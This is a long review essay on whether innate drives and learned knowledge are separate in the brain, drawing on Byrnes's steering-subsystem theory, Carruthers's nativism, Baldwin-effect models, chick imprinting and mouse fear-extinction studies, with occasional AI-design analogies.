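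The review explains this by comparing the brain to software. Engineers can often improve an artificial network by adding more weights to the same design, and evolution seems to have enlarged the human cortex in a similar way, by making more copies of what was already there. The brainstem is more like tax software, which needs separate code for each rule and exception. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order while the animal isn't breathing in, and the review counts it as one of hundreds of such patterns.

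On this account, the steering subsystem is also the brain's reward function. The chess program AlphaZero received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it learned all its strategy from that signal. An animal needs many more reward signals, because it has to avoid thirst, cold, suffocation, infection and loneliness, often without a second chance.

The atlases are good evidence that evolution built the two sets of regions differently. They don't show what the regions do, because a cell's active genes don't reveal its job. To explain the pattern, the review proposes a link between having many cell types and built-in drives, but some of its own details suggest the link is loose. The retina, for instance, has dozens of highly specialised cell types, and it processes images. The thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex among other things, is also among the most varied regions, and the review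 assigns it to neither subsystem. Having many cell types may therefore be a sign of specialised wiring in general, of which drives are one example.

Evidence about function has to come from experiments on the cells. The review lists rodent studies in which stimulating particular groups of cells produced thirst, itch, nausea or the urge to breathe. Doctors who stimulated the human midbrain or hypothalamus have occasionally triggered despair or shame. These results fit the theory well, but stimulation can show only that the cells can start a state, which may itself arise elsewhere in the brain.

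The steering regions also change during life. Puberty, body fat and social rank all alter the strength of an animal's drives, which the review compares to updating the figures in tax software without rewriting its rules. But one study it cites traced a change that experience made to an innate social behaviour to long-term potentiation in the hypothalamus. Long-term potentiation is a lasting strengthening of connections between neurons that neuroscientists usually associate with memory, so at least some of the steering subsystem may learn by the same means as the rest of the brain.

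The review is also not independent support for Byrnes, because it credits him with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and with helping during the writing. It thanks Marblestone too. The atlases are independent evidence, though, since other teams made them for other purposes.

### Many innate ways of learning

Byrnes treats the cortex as a general-purpose learner, but Carruthers thinks that much of learning is specialised. In *Innateness in Mind* he defends a modern nativism that mostly posits innate *domain-specific* learning mechanisms, each for one kind of problem. His opponents, whom he calls empiricists, think that a few general mechanisms account for nearly all learning. Both sides agree that people learn most of what they know.

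Some of Carruthers's evidence is about knowledge. Newborns can tell a group of five things from a group of ten, but not fifteen from twenty, and they become more precise with experience. Babies who see a toy duck go behind a screen are not surprised when a toy truck of about the same size and shape comes out at the right moment. He takes this as a sign of a built-in system that tracks the position and speed of objects but ignores what they are.

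His discussion of motivation is more relevant to drives. Animals have separate systems for food, water, warmth, fear, anger, mating and the care of young, each with its own triggers and typical responses. All of these systems rate things as good or bad to some degree, which gives the animal a common scale for choosing between, say, a meal and safety. In each system, the animal has some innate likes and dislikes and can learn new ones.

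This is persuasive because the systems learn in different ways. People may need to try a new food many times before they like it, but vomiting once after a chicken salad can put them off chicken for good, though not off salad. Carruthers suggests that nausea triggers a search of memory for the food most likely to have caused it. A single learning process that handled everything would at least need special innate settings for food and sickness.

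Humans seem to have further drives of their own. Deaf children whose families don't sign, and who never meet other deaf people, invent gestures that let them tell stories and talk about absent things. Their parents often pick up cruder versions from them, so the children can't have learned the system at home. The children still have to invent and practise the gestures, so this is a particularly clear case of an unlearned drive and flexible learning working together.

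### Picking up a culture's values

Carruthers thinks human nature is above all an adaptation for living in a culture. People tend to copy the majority, and they copy prestigious people even in matters unrelated to their prestige. Children copy every step of a demonstration, including the pointless ones, if an adult first signals that it is a lesson. Carruthers also accepts the proposal that people have an innate *norm psychology*, a system that identifies the rules of their group and makes them want to follow and enforce those rules as ends in themselves.

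His most original suggestion is that people can absorb values quickly because their beliefs change what they enjoy. People enjoy a wine more if they think it is expensive. In one study, patients with chronic back pain that had no known physical cause learned to think of it as a false alarm from the brain. Their pain fell a great deal, and much of the improvement remained a year later.

Carruthers explains the *choice effect* in the same way. When people have to choose between two things they like equally, they afterwards prefer the one they picked. This happens even in people with severe amnesia, who soon forget having chosen, and in people whom experimenters have tricked into thinking they chose. Carruthers suggests that people interpret their own behaviour as they would anyone else's, conclude that the thing they picked must be better, and like it more because of that belief. He says nobody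 has tested this explanation.

Beliefs interfere with feelings much more than with vision, and it is odd that evolution would allow this. Carruthers answers that the real value of a food or custom is often hard to detect, and that a group's habits usually suit its surroundings. In a small community, anyone who didn't share those habits also risked ridicule or exile, and pretending to share them would have been hard to keep up.

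The mechanism shows that likes and dislikes of every kind resemble pain in the way described earlier, in that they can be separate drives without being encapsulated. An engineer copying the human arrangement would therefore also have to let beliefs influence these drives. Carruthers calls the mechanism domain-general and is unsure whether it counts as nativist or empiricist.

He argues that it isn't just a by-product of general intelligence, because he knows of no evidence that intelligent people respond more strongly to placebos. That is fairly weak support, since researchers may not have looked hard for such evidence. He also says at the start that he will spend little time on empiricist arguments, so he gives no detailed answer to Heyes's proposal that culture teaches people many of their apparently innate social skills.

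### How a learned trick could become an instinct

Instinct and learning may be separate parts of an animal even if each has shaped the other's evolution. *Not so Basic Instinct* (2026) starts from the *Baldwin effect*, in which a behaviour that animals at first have to learn becomes innate over generations.

Suppose some animals discover how to crack a nutritious nut with a stone. Those that enjoy playing with stones will learn the trick sooner, eat better and leave more offspring. Over many generations, selection can favour one such tendency after another until the animals hardly need to learn the trick at all. No animal passes on what it has learned, but because the trick can be learned, genes that make it easier to learn are an advantage.

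Without learning, an animal with half of the right genes would be no better off than one with none, and selection could not favor the trick until the whole of it appeared by luck. The paper borrows Daniel Dennett's image of the complete trick as a telegraph pole standing alone on a plain. Learning surrounds the pole with a slope that evolution can climb. A 1987 simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan confirmed that even simple learning can greatly speed up evolution.

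The paper models mathematically when one more step of such a trick will become innate. The trick has *N* steps, of which *m* are already innate. An animal learns each of the others with probability *q* and gets the benefit *B* only if every step works, so its chance of success is *q*^(*N*−*m*). Each step it has to learn lowers its net benefit by *l*, and each innate step lowers it by *g*, for example because of the gene's side effects.

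Now a mutant appears with one more innate step. Its chance of success is *q*^(*N*−*m*−1), so its expected benefit goes up by *B* *q*^(*N*−*m*−1) (1 − *q*). It also saves the learning cost *l* but pays the genetic cost *g*. The mutation spreads when

*B* *q*^(*N*−*m*−1) (1 − *q*) + *l* > *g*.

Take a trick with five steps, and let *B* = 10, *q* = 0.8, *l* = 0.1 and *g* = 1.

| Steps already innate (*m*) | Chance of success now | Chance with one more innate step | Left side of the condition | Does the mutation spread? |
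|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.92 | No |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 1.12 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 1.38 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.70 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 2.10 | Yes |

The left side grows because the animal benefits only if it completes the whole trick. Making one step certain helps little if the animal will probably fail at another, and helps more as the other steps become reliable. This creates a threshold. A population that starts with no innate steps will go on learning the whole trick, because the drawbacks of the first innate step outweigh its benefit. If that step becomes established anyway, perhaps by chance, the other four will follow, so two species facing the same nut could end up with very different minds.

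A step that is hard to learn can also get a population over the threshold. Suppose animals learn one of the five steps only half the time, and everything else stays the same. The left side for that step is then 2.15, so it becomes innate first. This raises the left side for each of the other steps from 0.61 to 1.12, so innate versions of them spread too. The paper therefore predicts that evolution fixes the hardest and most burdensome steps first, and that each fixed step then tends to help fix the others.

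The table keeps *q* fixed, but in the full model learning ability also evolves. The paper argues that the best value of *q* falls as steps become innate, because learning has less to do. That holds for good learners but not in general. The benefit from a small improvement in *q* is proportional to *B*(*N* − *m*)*q*^(*N*−*m*−1). With *q* at 0.8, that expression is 20.5 in the table's first two rows and falls to 10 by the last, but with *q* at 0.5 it rises from 3.1 to 10. The paper overlooks this because it says that *q*^(*N*−*m*−1) shrinks as *m* grows, but that term actually grows for any *q* between 0 and 1.

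### Why instinct and learning might grow together

In the model so far, instinct and learning mostly compete. The conclusion that they can grow together comes from a second model, which compares brains of different sizes. In this model, a larger brain has room for more behaviours, each of which can be innate or learned. The benefit of learning rises quickly with brain size and then levels off. The benefit of instinct keeps rising, because a large brain can combine many innate routines efficiently and because encoding each one takes fewer resources.

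In an invented example, a small brain might get a benefit of 0.5 from an innate behaviour and 0.3 from a learned one, so it relies on instinct. A medium brain gets 0.6 and 0.8, so it relies on learning. A large brain gets 1.1 and 0.9, so it relies on instinct again. *Not so Basic Instinct* explains this by comparing extra brain capacity to a shopper's extra income. When one product improves, people buy it in place of another, which economists call a *substitution effect*. When people become richer, they can buy more of both, which is an *income effect*.

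The prediction that instinct returns depends on the assumed shapes of the two curves. According to the paper, many of its quantities are hard to measure, and its model is better for generating ideas than for making precise predictions. The equation also gives every behaviour the same two payoffs at a given brain size, so an animal's behaviours are either all innate or all learned. Read literally, this means that a large-brained animal would be excellent at learning but all its behaviours would be innate.

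A third model produces a real mixture of innate and learned behaviour by splitting behaviour into building blocks, such as grasping, and the links that put them in order for a particular task. An animal can use the same building block in many tasks, which multiplies the benefit of making it innate. In the nut example, if other uses of the first step doubled its benefit, the left side would be 1.74 instead of 0.92 and the step would spread at once. A link that is useful for only one task lacks this extra benefit. Selection should therefore tend to produce innate building blocks that animals combine through learning, although a link that is very hard to learn could also become innate.

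Some evidence supports this pattern. In rats, many basic patterns of muscle activity controlled by the spinal cord appear soon after birth and stay much the same even when researchers prevent normal movement. Inexperienced ravens are unselective about the nest material they gather, but their building movements resemble those of experienced adults. These examples are about movement, however, and the model explains little about drives. It assumes that an animal already finds nuts rewarding.

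The paper is also unclear about whether instinct and learning are physically separate. It says that the different pressures on building blocks and links would explain why the brain keeps instinct and learning in distinct circuits. But it also predicts that instincts should be in or near the circuits that support fast learning, because that is where the behaviours began. It notes that some of the molecules that wire up a developing brain also help adults form memories. If the prediction is right, an instinct that evolved from a learned skill could be much harder to separate from learning than a drive in the hypothalamus would be.

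## Whether a built-in drive can refer to things an animal has to learn about

A built-in detector is enough to make a mouse run from a swooping bird. But people also react strongly to things that no simple detector could pick out, such as a friend's envy or the news that they are dying. People first have to learn what envy and death are. If genes can't specify where in the brain those concepts will form, it is hard to see how genes could attach a fear or a desire to them.

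Byrnes calls this the *symbol grounding problem*. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), he imagines an acquaintance, Rita, making a political remark that implies he is stupid. Some pattern of activity in his cortex represents the remark, and a fixed circuit in his hypothalamus or brainstem has to respond to that pattern. Saying that the brain learns the connection doesn't help much, because learning needs a signal that indicates when the connection is right, and something has to supply that signal.

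Without a solution, the mixed view could still explain why people dislike bitterness and pain, but it would have to attribute most of what adults care about to the learned part of the brain.

### Turner's argument that genes can't reach learned concepts

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that genes cannot build circuits that detect most of the ideas people care about. He starts with an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a concept of trees, but nobody knows before training which connections will encode it, or how, so nobody can write a program in advance that reads off the AI's estimate of how many trees there are. Yann LeCun's proposed AI design, which combines fixed drives with learned parts, faces the same difficulty.

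Turner thinks genes face the same problem as the engineer. Like Byrnes, he assumes that the cortex learns its content from scratch, so the concept of death will form in a different set of neurons in each person. Even the general area that handles language varies between people. He concludes that genes can't specify a circuit that fires only when a person thinks about death. He says the same about circuits for noticing that one is being scammed, that somebody has higher status, or that a story is fictional.

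He accepts innate detectors connected to the senses, because those signals arrive in predictable places. Genes could, for example, connect the retina to a circuit that releases reward in response to cute faces. He thinks love of family and fear of death develop from simple rewards like this one, general learning, and some inherited settings for how each brain region learns.

One possible reply is that concepts form in predictable places relative to one another, so a circuit could locate "person" by its distance from simpler visual concepts. Turner answers that people blind from birth use their cortex very differently and still care about other people. A commenter objected that brains with different physical layouts might run the same algorithm. That is possible, but it doesn't explain how a circuit built by genes, which can connect only to tissue, could locate a place in an algorithm.

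Turner first put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events of this kind at 4%, then raised it to 8% after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He later cut it to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's 1950s critique of instinct. These are subjective estimates, and people who disagree with him have no better ones.

Fear of death may be a poor example of a built-in drive that refers to something learned, because people could come to fear death without any special circuit. Someone who wants anything can work out that dying would prevent them from getting it. Children often have to learn that death is bad, and Byrnes also doubts that the fear is built in. The desire for respect is harder to explain this way, since people seem to want respect even when it brings them nothing else.

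### Miller's objections

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that genes don't have to locate anything in a finished brain. A mutation produces a slightly different brain, and if that brain works better, the mutation spreads. Genes build spines, retinas and immune systems in this way, through thousands of interactions that nobody fully understands. Miller concluded that our failure to imagine how genes could produce a fear of death isn't evidence that they can't.

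A reader defended Turner by distinguishing evolution from development. Selection can favour people who avoid dying, but that leaves open what it changes in the growing brain. For the blink reflex, it could change the instructions for building a circuit in the brainstem. Babies aren't born with an abstract fear of dying or a desire for banknotes, so any instructions for developing these must rely on a lot of experience.

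This seems right, and it weakens Miller's comparison with the spine. A spine grows in a fixed position in the embryo, where chemical signals can guide its parts into place, but a concept that a child learns at six has no such position. Still, Miller has a point that real developmental recipes are often too complicated to guess, which is a reason to be less confident than the 3% estimate implies.

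Miller's other objection is that human values are *heritable*, meaning that genetic differences account for some of the differences between people. He cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 49%. Political and religious values are moderately heritable, and growing up in the same household often makes little difference. Miller also thinks Turner's account implies that the influence of genes should fade as people gain experience, but the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood.

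But a trait's heritability doesn't show how genes affect it. Genes build feet, but the number of feet a person has is barely heritable because accidents cause most of the variation. Playing basketball is fairly heritable, perhaps mostly because height is. Byrnes plausibly attributes the rise in heritability with age to people with similar innate drives gradually settling into similar ways of living. For example, a child whose drives would make authoritarian politics appealing can't become an authoritarian before hearing the arguments for it.

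Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope took up the same objection in 2023 on the AI safety podcast AXRP. He denied defending a blank slate, and said his first guess for any trait was that genes and environment matter about equally. When the host asked how genes could affect how often someone prays, Pope suggested that they might make the feeling of awe more rewarding for some people than for others. He admitted that this was one of the harder cases. Twin studies alone can't show whether he is right, because they would give the same result whether genes worked through awe or through a circuit that somehow detects religion.

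### When an indirect route counts as specification

Other critics accepted that genes can't refer directly to a concept, but questioned how much this matters. Ngo remarked that one person's "roundabout methods" might be another's "directly specifying". A commenter suggested that a genome could hold a few compressed examples of trees, and that a circuit could later search for the neuron that responded most strongly to all of them. The examples would only have to distinguish the right concept from others in the brain, which is much easier than defining it. Turner replied that ideas like this often sound workable but fail when someone tries them.

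Another commenter pointed out that animals had circuits for hunger, danger and mating long before they had a cortex. If the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, each concept becomes tied to those older circuits as it forms. The thought of an armed stranger, for instance, can set off the body's fear response. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the mechanism works for abstract ideas.

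The most useful suggestion was to test whether a genetic change could alter how people think about seeking power and have no other visible effect. If it could, genes would have fine control over that value, even if the mechanism were indirect. The test is also close to asking whether the value is a module. A gene that made people more sensitive to praise, and so more ambitious, polite and anxious, would fail the test.

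### How a fixed circuit can get hold of a concept

Byrnes's solution uses a part that learns but has a fixed output. He calls it a *short-term predictor*, and it works in four steps:

1. An innate detector in the brainstem fires on a crude cue, such as a small skittering shape, and sets off alarm.
2. The predictor receives signals from across the cortex and tries to anticipate the alarm.
3. Whenever it gets this wrong, its connections change. Connections from whatever best predicts the alarm grow stronger.
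4. Eventually the predictor responds to the concept of a spider even when the detector doesn't fire.

Genes have to specify where the predictor is and where its output goes, but not where the concept of a spider will form, because learning finds that location.

An invented example shows how the predictor settles on the right concept. Suppose three concepts in the cortex connect to the predictor, and each connection starts at zero. The predicted alarm is the sum of the connections from the active concepts. After each event, every active connection changes by 0.4 times the error, which is the actual alarm minus the predicted alarm.

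| Event | Actual alarm | Predicted alarm | "Spider" afterwards | "Cellar" afterwards | "Kitchen" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in the cellar | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Cellar, no spider | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Spider in the kitchen | 1 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Kitchen, no spider | 0 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

After the first encounter, the cellar is as alarming as the spider. Later encounters separate the two, because only the spider keeps occurring with the alarm. If somebody on a train now says "there's a spider behind you", the spider concept becomes active and the predictor outputs 0.64, even though the detector has detected nothing.

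That last event also creates a problem, because the detector raised no alarm. The same learning rule would therefore cut the spider connection from 0.64 to 0.38, and a few more conversations about spiders would remove the fear. Byrnes proposes two remedies. The fixed circuit can raise the alarm itself in response to the prediction, which makes the prediction correct. Or the brain can turn off the predictor's learning unless the person is focused on what is in front of them.

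An experiment that Pope described on AXRP suggests that something like this happens in rats. Experimenters sprayed very salty water into the rats' mouths, and the rats learned to keep away from the sprayer. The experimenters then injected them with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, and the rats went straight to the sprayer. All their experiences with it had been bad, so ordinary reward learning can't explain the change. Pope, following Byrnes, proposes that a built-in predictor of salty tastes had learned to respond to the sprayer, and that a fixed circuit then attracted the rats to whatever predicted salt.

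Rats didn't evolve to want a laboratory sprayer, so this is good evidence that a fixed drive can have a learned object. But the sprayer is closely connected with a taste, and a taste has its own nerve. The four steps can't begin without a crude cue, and when commenters proposed similar mechanisms for more abstract concerns, Turner asked what the crude cue for being cheated could possibly be.

### Chicks, boxes and stuffed hens

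The classic case is a young bird's attachment to its mother, which forms through *filial imprinting*. *Mechanisms of avian imprinting* explains that a newly hatched chick or duckling will at first approach any conspicuous object. After some experience with one object, the bird stays close to it, avoids new ones, and makes shrill calls when it disappears. The object is usually the mother, but it can also be a moving box.

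Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn (1992), in *Predispositions and learning*, distinguished at least two processes behind this attachment. Chicks learn to recognise things they have seen, and they also have an unlearned tendency to approach anything that resembles an adult of their own species. When chicks chose between a rotating red box and a rotating stuffed fowl, they increasingly preferred the fowl as time passed, even if they had already been exposed to the red box.

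The unlearned tendency responds to rough cues. Johnson and Horn took apart a stuffed jungle fowl, showed chicks the pieces in different arrangements, and traced the fowl's appeal to its head and neck. *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* tested chicks that had hatched in darkness by showing them animations made of points of light. The chicks preferred points that moved like an animal, even when that animal was a cat rather than a hen.

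Chicks learn something much more exact. McCabe (2026) reports in *Filial Imprinting* that after four 50-minute sessions with a lifelike model hen, chicks could tell it from another model with similar plumage. Genes couldn't supply that knowledge in advance, since they can't specify which hen will be there when the egg hatches.

The memory depends on a small region of the forebrain called the IMM. According to McCabe, chicks don't imprint if researchers remove this region from both sides of the brain beforehand, and the researchers detected no other effects on behaviour. However, the damage only partly prevented imprinting when the training object was a stuffed jungle fowl instead of a box or cylinder. Chicks without the region were still drawn to something shaped like a hen. The learned memory can therefore be removed without removing the unlearned preference.

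In another experiment, researchers stimulated the IMM with electrical pulses at one of two rates, for five hours in total. The chicks later approached a light flashing at the rate of the pulses they had received. Stimulating two visual areas of the forebrain didn't have this effect. Evolution can't have prepared chicks to follow a flashing light, because hens don't flash. The stimulation had apparently created a memory of an object, and the chicks' urge to approach then applied to that object.

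These results fit the idea of a fixed drive with a learned object, but they don't show exactly how the two are connected. Byrnes suggests that a simple visual area in a gosling's midbrain detects something vaguely like a mother and trains a predictor to recognise it. After a few hours, the learning stops permanently, and the predictor's output then makes staying close to that object rewarding. He says he hasn't read enough of the research to know whether this is correct.

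The innate detector may do less than he proposes. In *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (2019), McCabe says that a young bird learns an object's features simply by being exposed to it. If so, the detector might just bring the chick close to a hen and keep her in view, while a separate process memorises whatever the chick sees. Genes would then influence what the chick learns by influencing what it sees, without supplying a teaching signal.

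The idea that learning ends permanently also looks too simple, at least for chicks. In an experiment that McCabe describes, seeing a new object the next day weakened the chicks' preference for the first one, although longer training made the preference more resistant. The chicks may still have been in their sensitive period, which lasts for days. A reader of Byrnes's essay raised a deeper problem. If the bird's other concepts keep changing, a frozen predictor will gradually stop matching them. Byrnes replied that the predictor would be hard to update, because after the sensitive period it has no independent signal to learn from. If it learned from its own confident guesses, it might keep track of the mother or end up responding to noise.

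*Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* links the unlearned preference for certain kinds of motion to activity in the lateral septum, one of the places where Byrnes expects to find learned predictors. The detector itself may be elsewhere, but the finding is a reason not to assume that everything innate lies in the brainstem and hypothalamus.

Human babies seem to have a similar arrangement. Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, argue that newborns have some inborn information about the structure of faces, which they call CONSPEC, and that it leads newborns to look at face-like patterns. A second system, CONLERN, learns what people look like but doesn't influence where babies look until they are two months old. So the crude inborn preference already guides where babies look while CONLERN is still learning from examples.

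### From faces to feelings

Explaining how an animal recognises its mother does not yet explain how a person can be hurt by Rita's remark. Byrnes tries to explain this in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). He once used envy as his main example of a social instinct, but now doubts that it is one. A child who seems to envy another child's juice box may just be frustrated at having no juice, and could feel much the same in front of an empty shop shelf.

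His new example is the desire to be liked and admired. He thinks it is innate partly because young children want admiration even when it gets them nothing. Adults, too, would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks thought highly of them than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for them. These everyday observations don't rule out that the desire is learned, but it is still a good test for his theory.

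In the theory, detectors for faces, voices and other signs of a person can each switch on a signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem that means roughly "I am thinking of a person". A learned predictor also switches the signal on when someone thinks of a person who is absent. Attention keeps the learning accurate. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, the brainstem forces their attention onto the spider, so they don't learn to fear Taylor Swift.

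A predictor learns from a person's own experience which activity in the cortex goes with pleasure. Byrnes suggests that when the "person" signal comes on, the brain stops attending to its own body for a fraction of a second. If the cortex represents pleasure at that moment, the pleasure probably belongs to the other person. A fixed circuit that receives the "person" and "pleasure" signals together can therefore react to someone else's pleasure without the genes having to specify where the cortex stores the concept of Rita.

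Byrnes then adds a signal for whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and another for how much the encounter matters. He presents the circuit in diagrams, but a rough formula for the reward *R* would be

*R* = *a* × *f* × *p*,

where *a* is how important the encounter feels, *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and *p* is positive if the other person seems pleased and negative if they seem to be suffering. Suppose *a* is 1 and somebody is in pain, so that *p* is −1. If that person is a friend (*f* = 1), the reward is −1, and the observer feels compassion. If the person is an enemy (*f* = −1), the reward is +1, and the observer enjoys it.

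According to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, the same circuit would make people want to be liked. Eye contact is especially good at activating it, and people who make eye contact are usually thinking about the person they are looking at. The circuit would therefore tend to reward people when others are pleased with *them*. That would explain why Rita's contempt hurts, even though the circuit contains no information about politics or stupidity.

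Byrnes's theory limits what social instincts can be about. Fixed circuits have signals for pleasure, fear and bodily arousal, but none for saxophones, so they can't react directly to someone looking at a saxophone. If Byrnes is right, the innate psychology of norms that Carruthers accepts could not detect a group's rules directly and would have to rely on other people's apparent approval and anger.

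Much of this is still guesswork. Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors, fairly confident about how feelings are read, and much less sure of the particular circuits, which he calls "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know where the "person" signal is, but suggests finding a face detector and tracing where its output goes. He cites a study in which rats freed trapped companions only if they felt friendly towards them, but points out that the rats may just have liked the sound of a happy squeak, which wouldn't require reading feelings. He also says he can't think of another way to build most social instincts if the rest of his theory is correct. This is weak support, because the same difficulty could be a reason to doubt that the cortex learns from scratch.

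### Where the drive ends and its object begins

A chick's attachment to its mother is partly innate and partly learned, and researchers can tell the two parts apart. Its attraction to heads and necks is innate, but it has to learn which hen to follow. This supports the mixed view's claim that a drive can be separate. It is also consistent with part of the integrated view, because what the animal comes to care about depends on the concepts in its learned store and on what was nearby when they formed, as well as on the drive. An engineer who copied this arrangement could fix the drive in advance but would also have to control the AI's early experience, or the AI might become attached to the wrong thing, as a chick can to a red box.

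The two views still differ on what happens once the attachment has formed. Suppose someone could switch off the circuit that makes closeness rewarding in a chick that had already imprinted. On Byrnes's account, the chick should gradually lose interest in its mother but still be able to tell her from other hens. If wanting and recognising have merged in one store, as the integrated view suggests, removing the chick's desire for its mother should also damage its ability to recognise her.

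## What brain and behaviour studies show about where instincts and memories are kept

In the experiments closest to that test, mice run for shelter when a dark disc grows overhead, but they can learn to ignore it. Researchers can then switch off parts of the brain to see whether the instinct to flee is still there despite the learning.

### Learning to ignore a shadow

Fleeing from the disc develops late for an instinct. According to *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, sixteen-day-old mice freeze or startle instead, and running to shelter becomes much more common between 21 and 28 days after birth. Laboratory mice reach that age without meeting a bird of prey, so they can't have learned the reaction from one, though they may need ordinary visual experience to develop it.

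In *Overwriting an instinct*, Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025) trained mice to stop fleeing by blocking the way to the shelter and showing them a series of harmless discs, faint at first and then darker. They adapted this training from Lenzi and colleagues. *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* reports that, after the original training, Lenzi's 59 mice stayed put in 171 of 177 trials.

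To find out where the lesson is stored, Mederos and colleagues used light to silence two parts of the brain at different times. These were a group of higher visual areas in the cortex and the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus, a small region next to the thalamus whose cells mostly inhibit other cells.

| Part silenced | When | What the mice did |
|---|---|---|
| Higher visual areas | Before any training | Fled as usual |
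| Higher visual areas | During training | Failed to learn, and still fled afterwards |
| Higher visual areas | After training | Went on ignoring the disc |
| Ventrolateral geniculate nucleus | After training | Fled again |

Most groups had only six to nine mice, but the differences were large. A mouse needs its higher visual cortex to learn that the disc is harmless, but not to flee from it or to remember what it has learned.

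The study also traced how mice learn to ignore the disc. Cells in the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus can inhibit the superior colliculus, the midbrain visual area that triggers the escape. Before training, other cells inhibit these geniculate cells. Training weakens that inhibition, so the geniculate cells respond more strongly to the disc and block the escape. The change depends on the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals. Mice couldn't learn to ignore the disc when the researchers blocked these chemicals in the region, and injecting a drug that mimics them stopped mice from fleeing for a long time without any training.

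In the coffee example, the only way to tell a separate drive from a merged memory was to erase what the person had learned. Silencing the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus is close to a temporary erasure, and it made the mice flee from the disc again. As soon as the light went off, ending the silencing, they went back to ignoring the disc. Mice that learn not to flee apparently still have the instinct to flee but have learned to suppress it.

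But this region also restrains escape in untrained mice. Fratzl, Koltchev and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior*, found that suppressing it lowers the threshold for escape, so some of the returning fear could be general jumpiness. Mederos and colleagues partly addressed this by targeting the cells that receive signals from the higher visual areas. Killing these cells before training made mice worse at learning, and activating them in untrained mice stopped the mice fleeing. However, the researchers never removed only the lesson from a trained mouse while leaving the region's other functions intact.

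The result favours the mixed view, but it doesn't fit that view's usual account of which parts of the brain do what. The ventrolateral geniculate nucleus isn't part of Byrnes's learning subsystem. Its cells resemble his short-term predictors, but those keep needing signals from the cortex, whereas trained mice managed without the higher visual areas. The instinct and the lesson seem to be separable, even though the lesson is only one connection away from the circuit it restrains.

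### One reaction with two sources

A mouse that has lost its fear of the disc can regain it. Conway, Autore and colleagues (2025), in *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses*, showed mice the disc repeatedly for six days, until the mice no longer froze or sheltered. The change lasted at least three weeks and carried over to an unfamiliar arena. After a single session in which the researchers paired the disc with an electric shock, the mice froze at the disc again the next day, although they didn't run for shelter. A shock without the disc didn't bring back the freezing.

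The restored fear looked much like the instinct but depended on different cells. In one group of eight mice, the researchers labelled cells in the ventral hippocampus that were active when the mice first saw the disc, so that light could switch them off. Switching them off during that first fright left the freezing unchanged, but switching them off after the shock stopped it. The freezing returned ninety seconds later, when the light was off. In a comparison group, with hippocampal cells labelled before the disc appeared, mice froze either way.

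Two mice can freeze at the same shadow, one because of an instinct and the other because of a memory, and an observer couldn't tell which was which by watching them. Behaviour that seems to blend instinct and memory completely, such as an adult's enjoyment of coffee, may likewise have separate sources in the brain.

It is less clear what happens to the original instinct. In recordings from the superior colliculus and a midbrain area that drives defensive reactions, the response to the disc faded over the six days and stayed low after the freezing returned. The learning may have changed the instinct's own circuit, which would support the integrated view, or inhibition from elsewhere may have suppressed the circuit, as in the other study. Conway and colleagues didn't test for such inhibition. However, counts of recently active cells showed that overall activity in these areas recovered after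 the shock.

Conway and colleagues also paired the shock with a disc that only darkened, which had never frightened the mice and still didn't afterwards. They conclude that the hippocampus had kept a memory of the first, innate fear and that this memory made relearning easy. If so, instinct leaves a record in the store of learned memories. But mice may connect a growing shadow with pain more readily than a darkening one, whatever they remember.

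### What amnesia separates

These experiments concern one instinct. The most famous evidence on a separate question, whether all learned material shares a single store, comes from a person.

In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Researchers wrote about him as H.M. until his death in 2008. After the operation he could hold a conversation and remember much of his early life, but he forgot new events within minutes. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, which is difficult at first. He improved over three days, although he never remembered having tried it before.

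The surgery took away his ability to remember new events but left his ability to learn a new skill. Patients with similar damage show the same pattern, which is strong evidence that people don't keep everything they learn in a single store. This evidence doesn't bear directly on drives, because events and skills are both learned.

In 1998, Paul Rozin and his colleagues studied the drive to eat in two severely amnesic patients by offering them a second lunch soon after they had finished the first. Both ate it, and they usually started on a third. Knowing when to stop eating seems to depend partly on remembering the last meal. A person can lose that memory and still have the drive to eat, but the drive then regulates how much they eat poorly.

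### One memory in many places

Recent maps of the mouse brain suggest that memories are spread much more widely than H.M.'s case suggested. In *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, Roy, Park and colleagues (2022) looked for every region that holds part of a mouse's memory of a box where it had received a shock.

The study used mice whose neurons light up permanently if they are active during a chosen period. It compared counts of these cells in 247 regions between mice in their home cages, mice in training and mice recalling the shock. A region scored well if its activity rose during training and reached a similar level during recall, and 117 regions passed. In 88 regions, more individual cells were active both times than chance would predict. The two methods gave matching results for about 60% of the regions.

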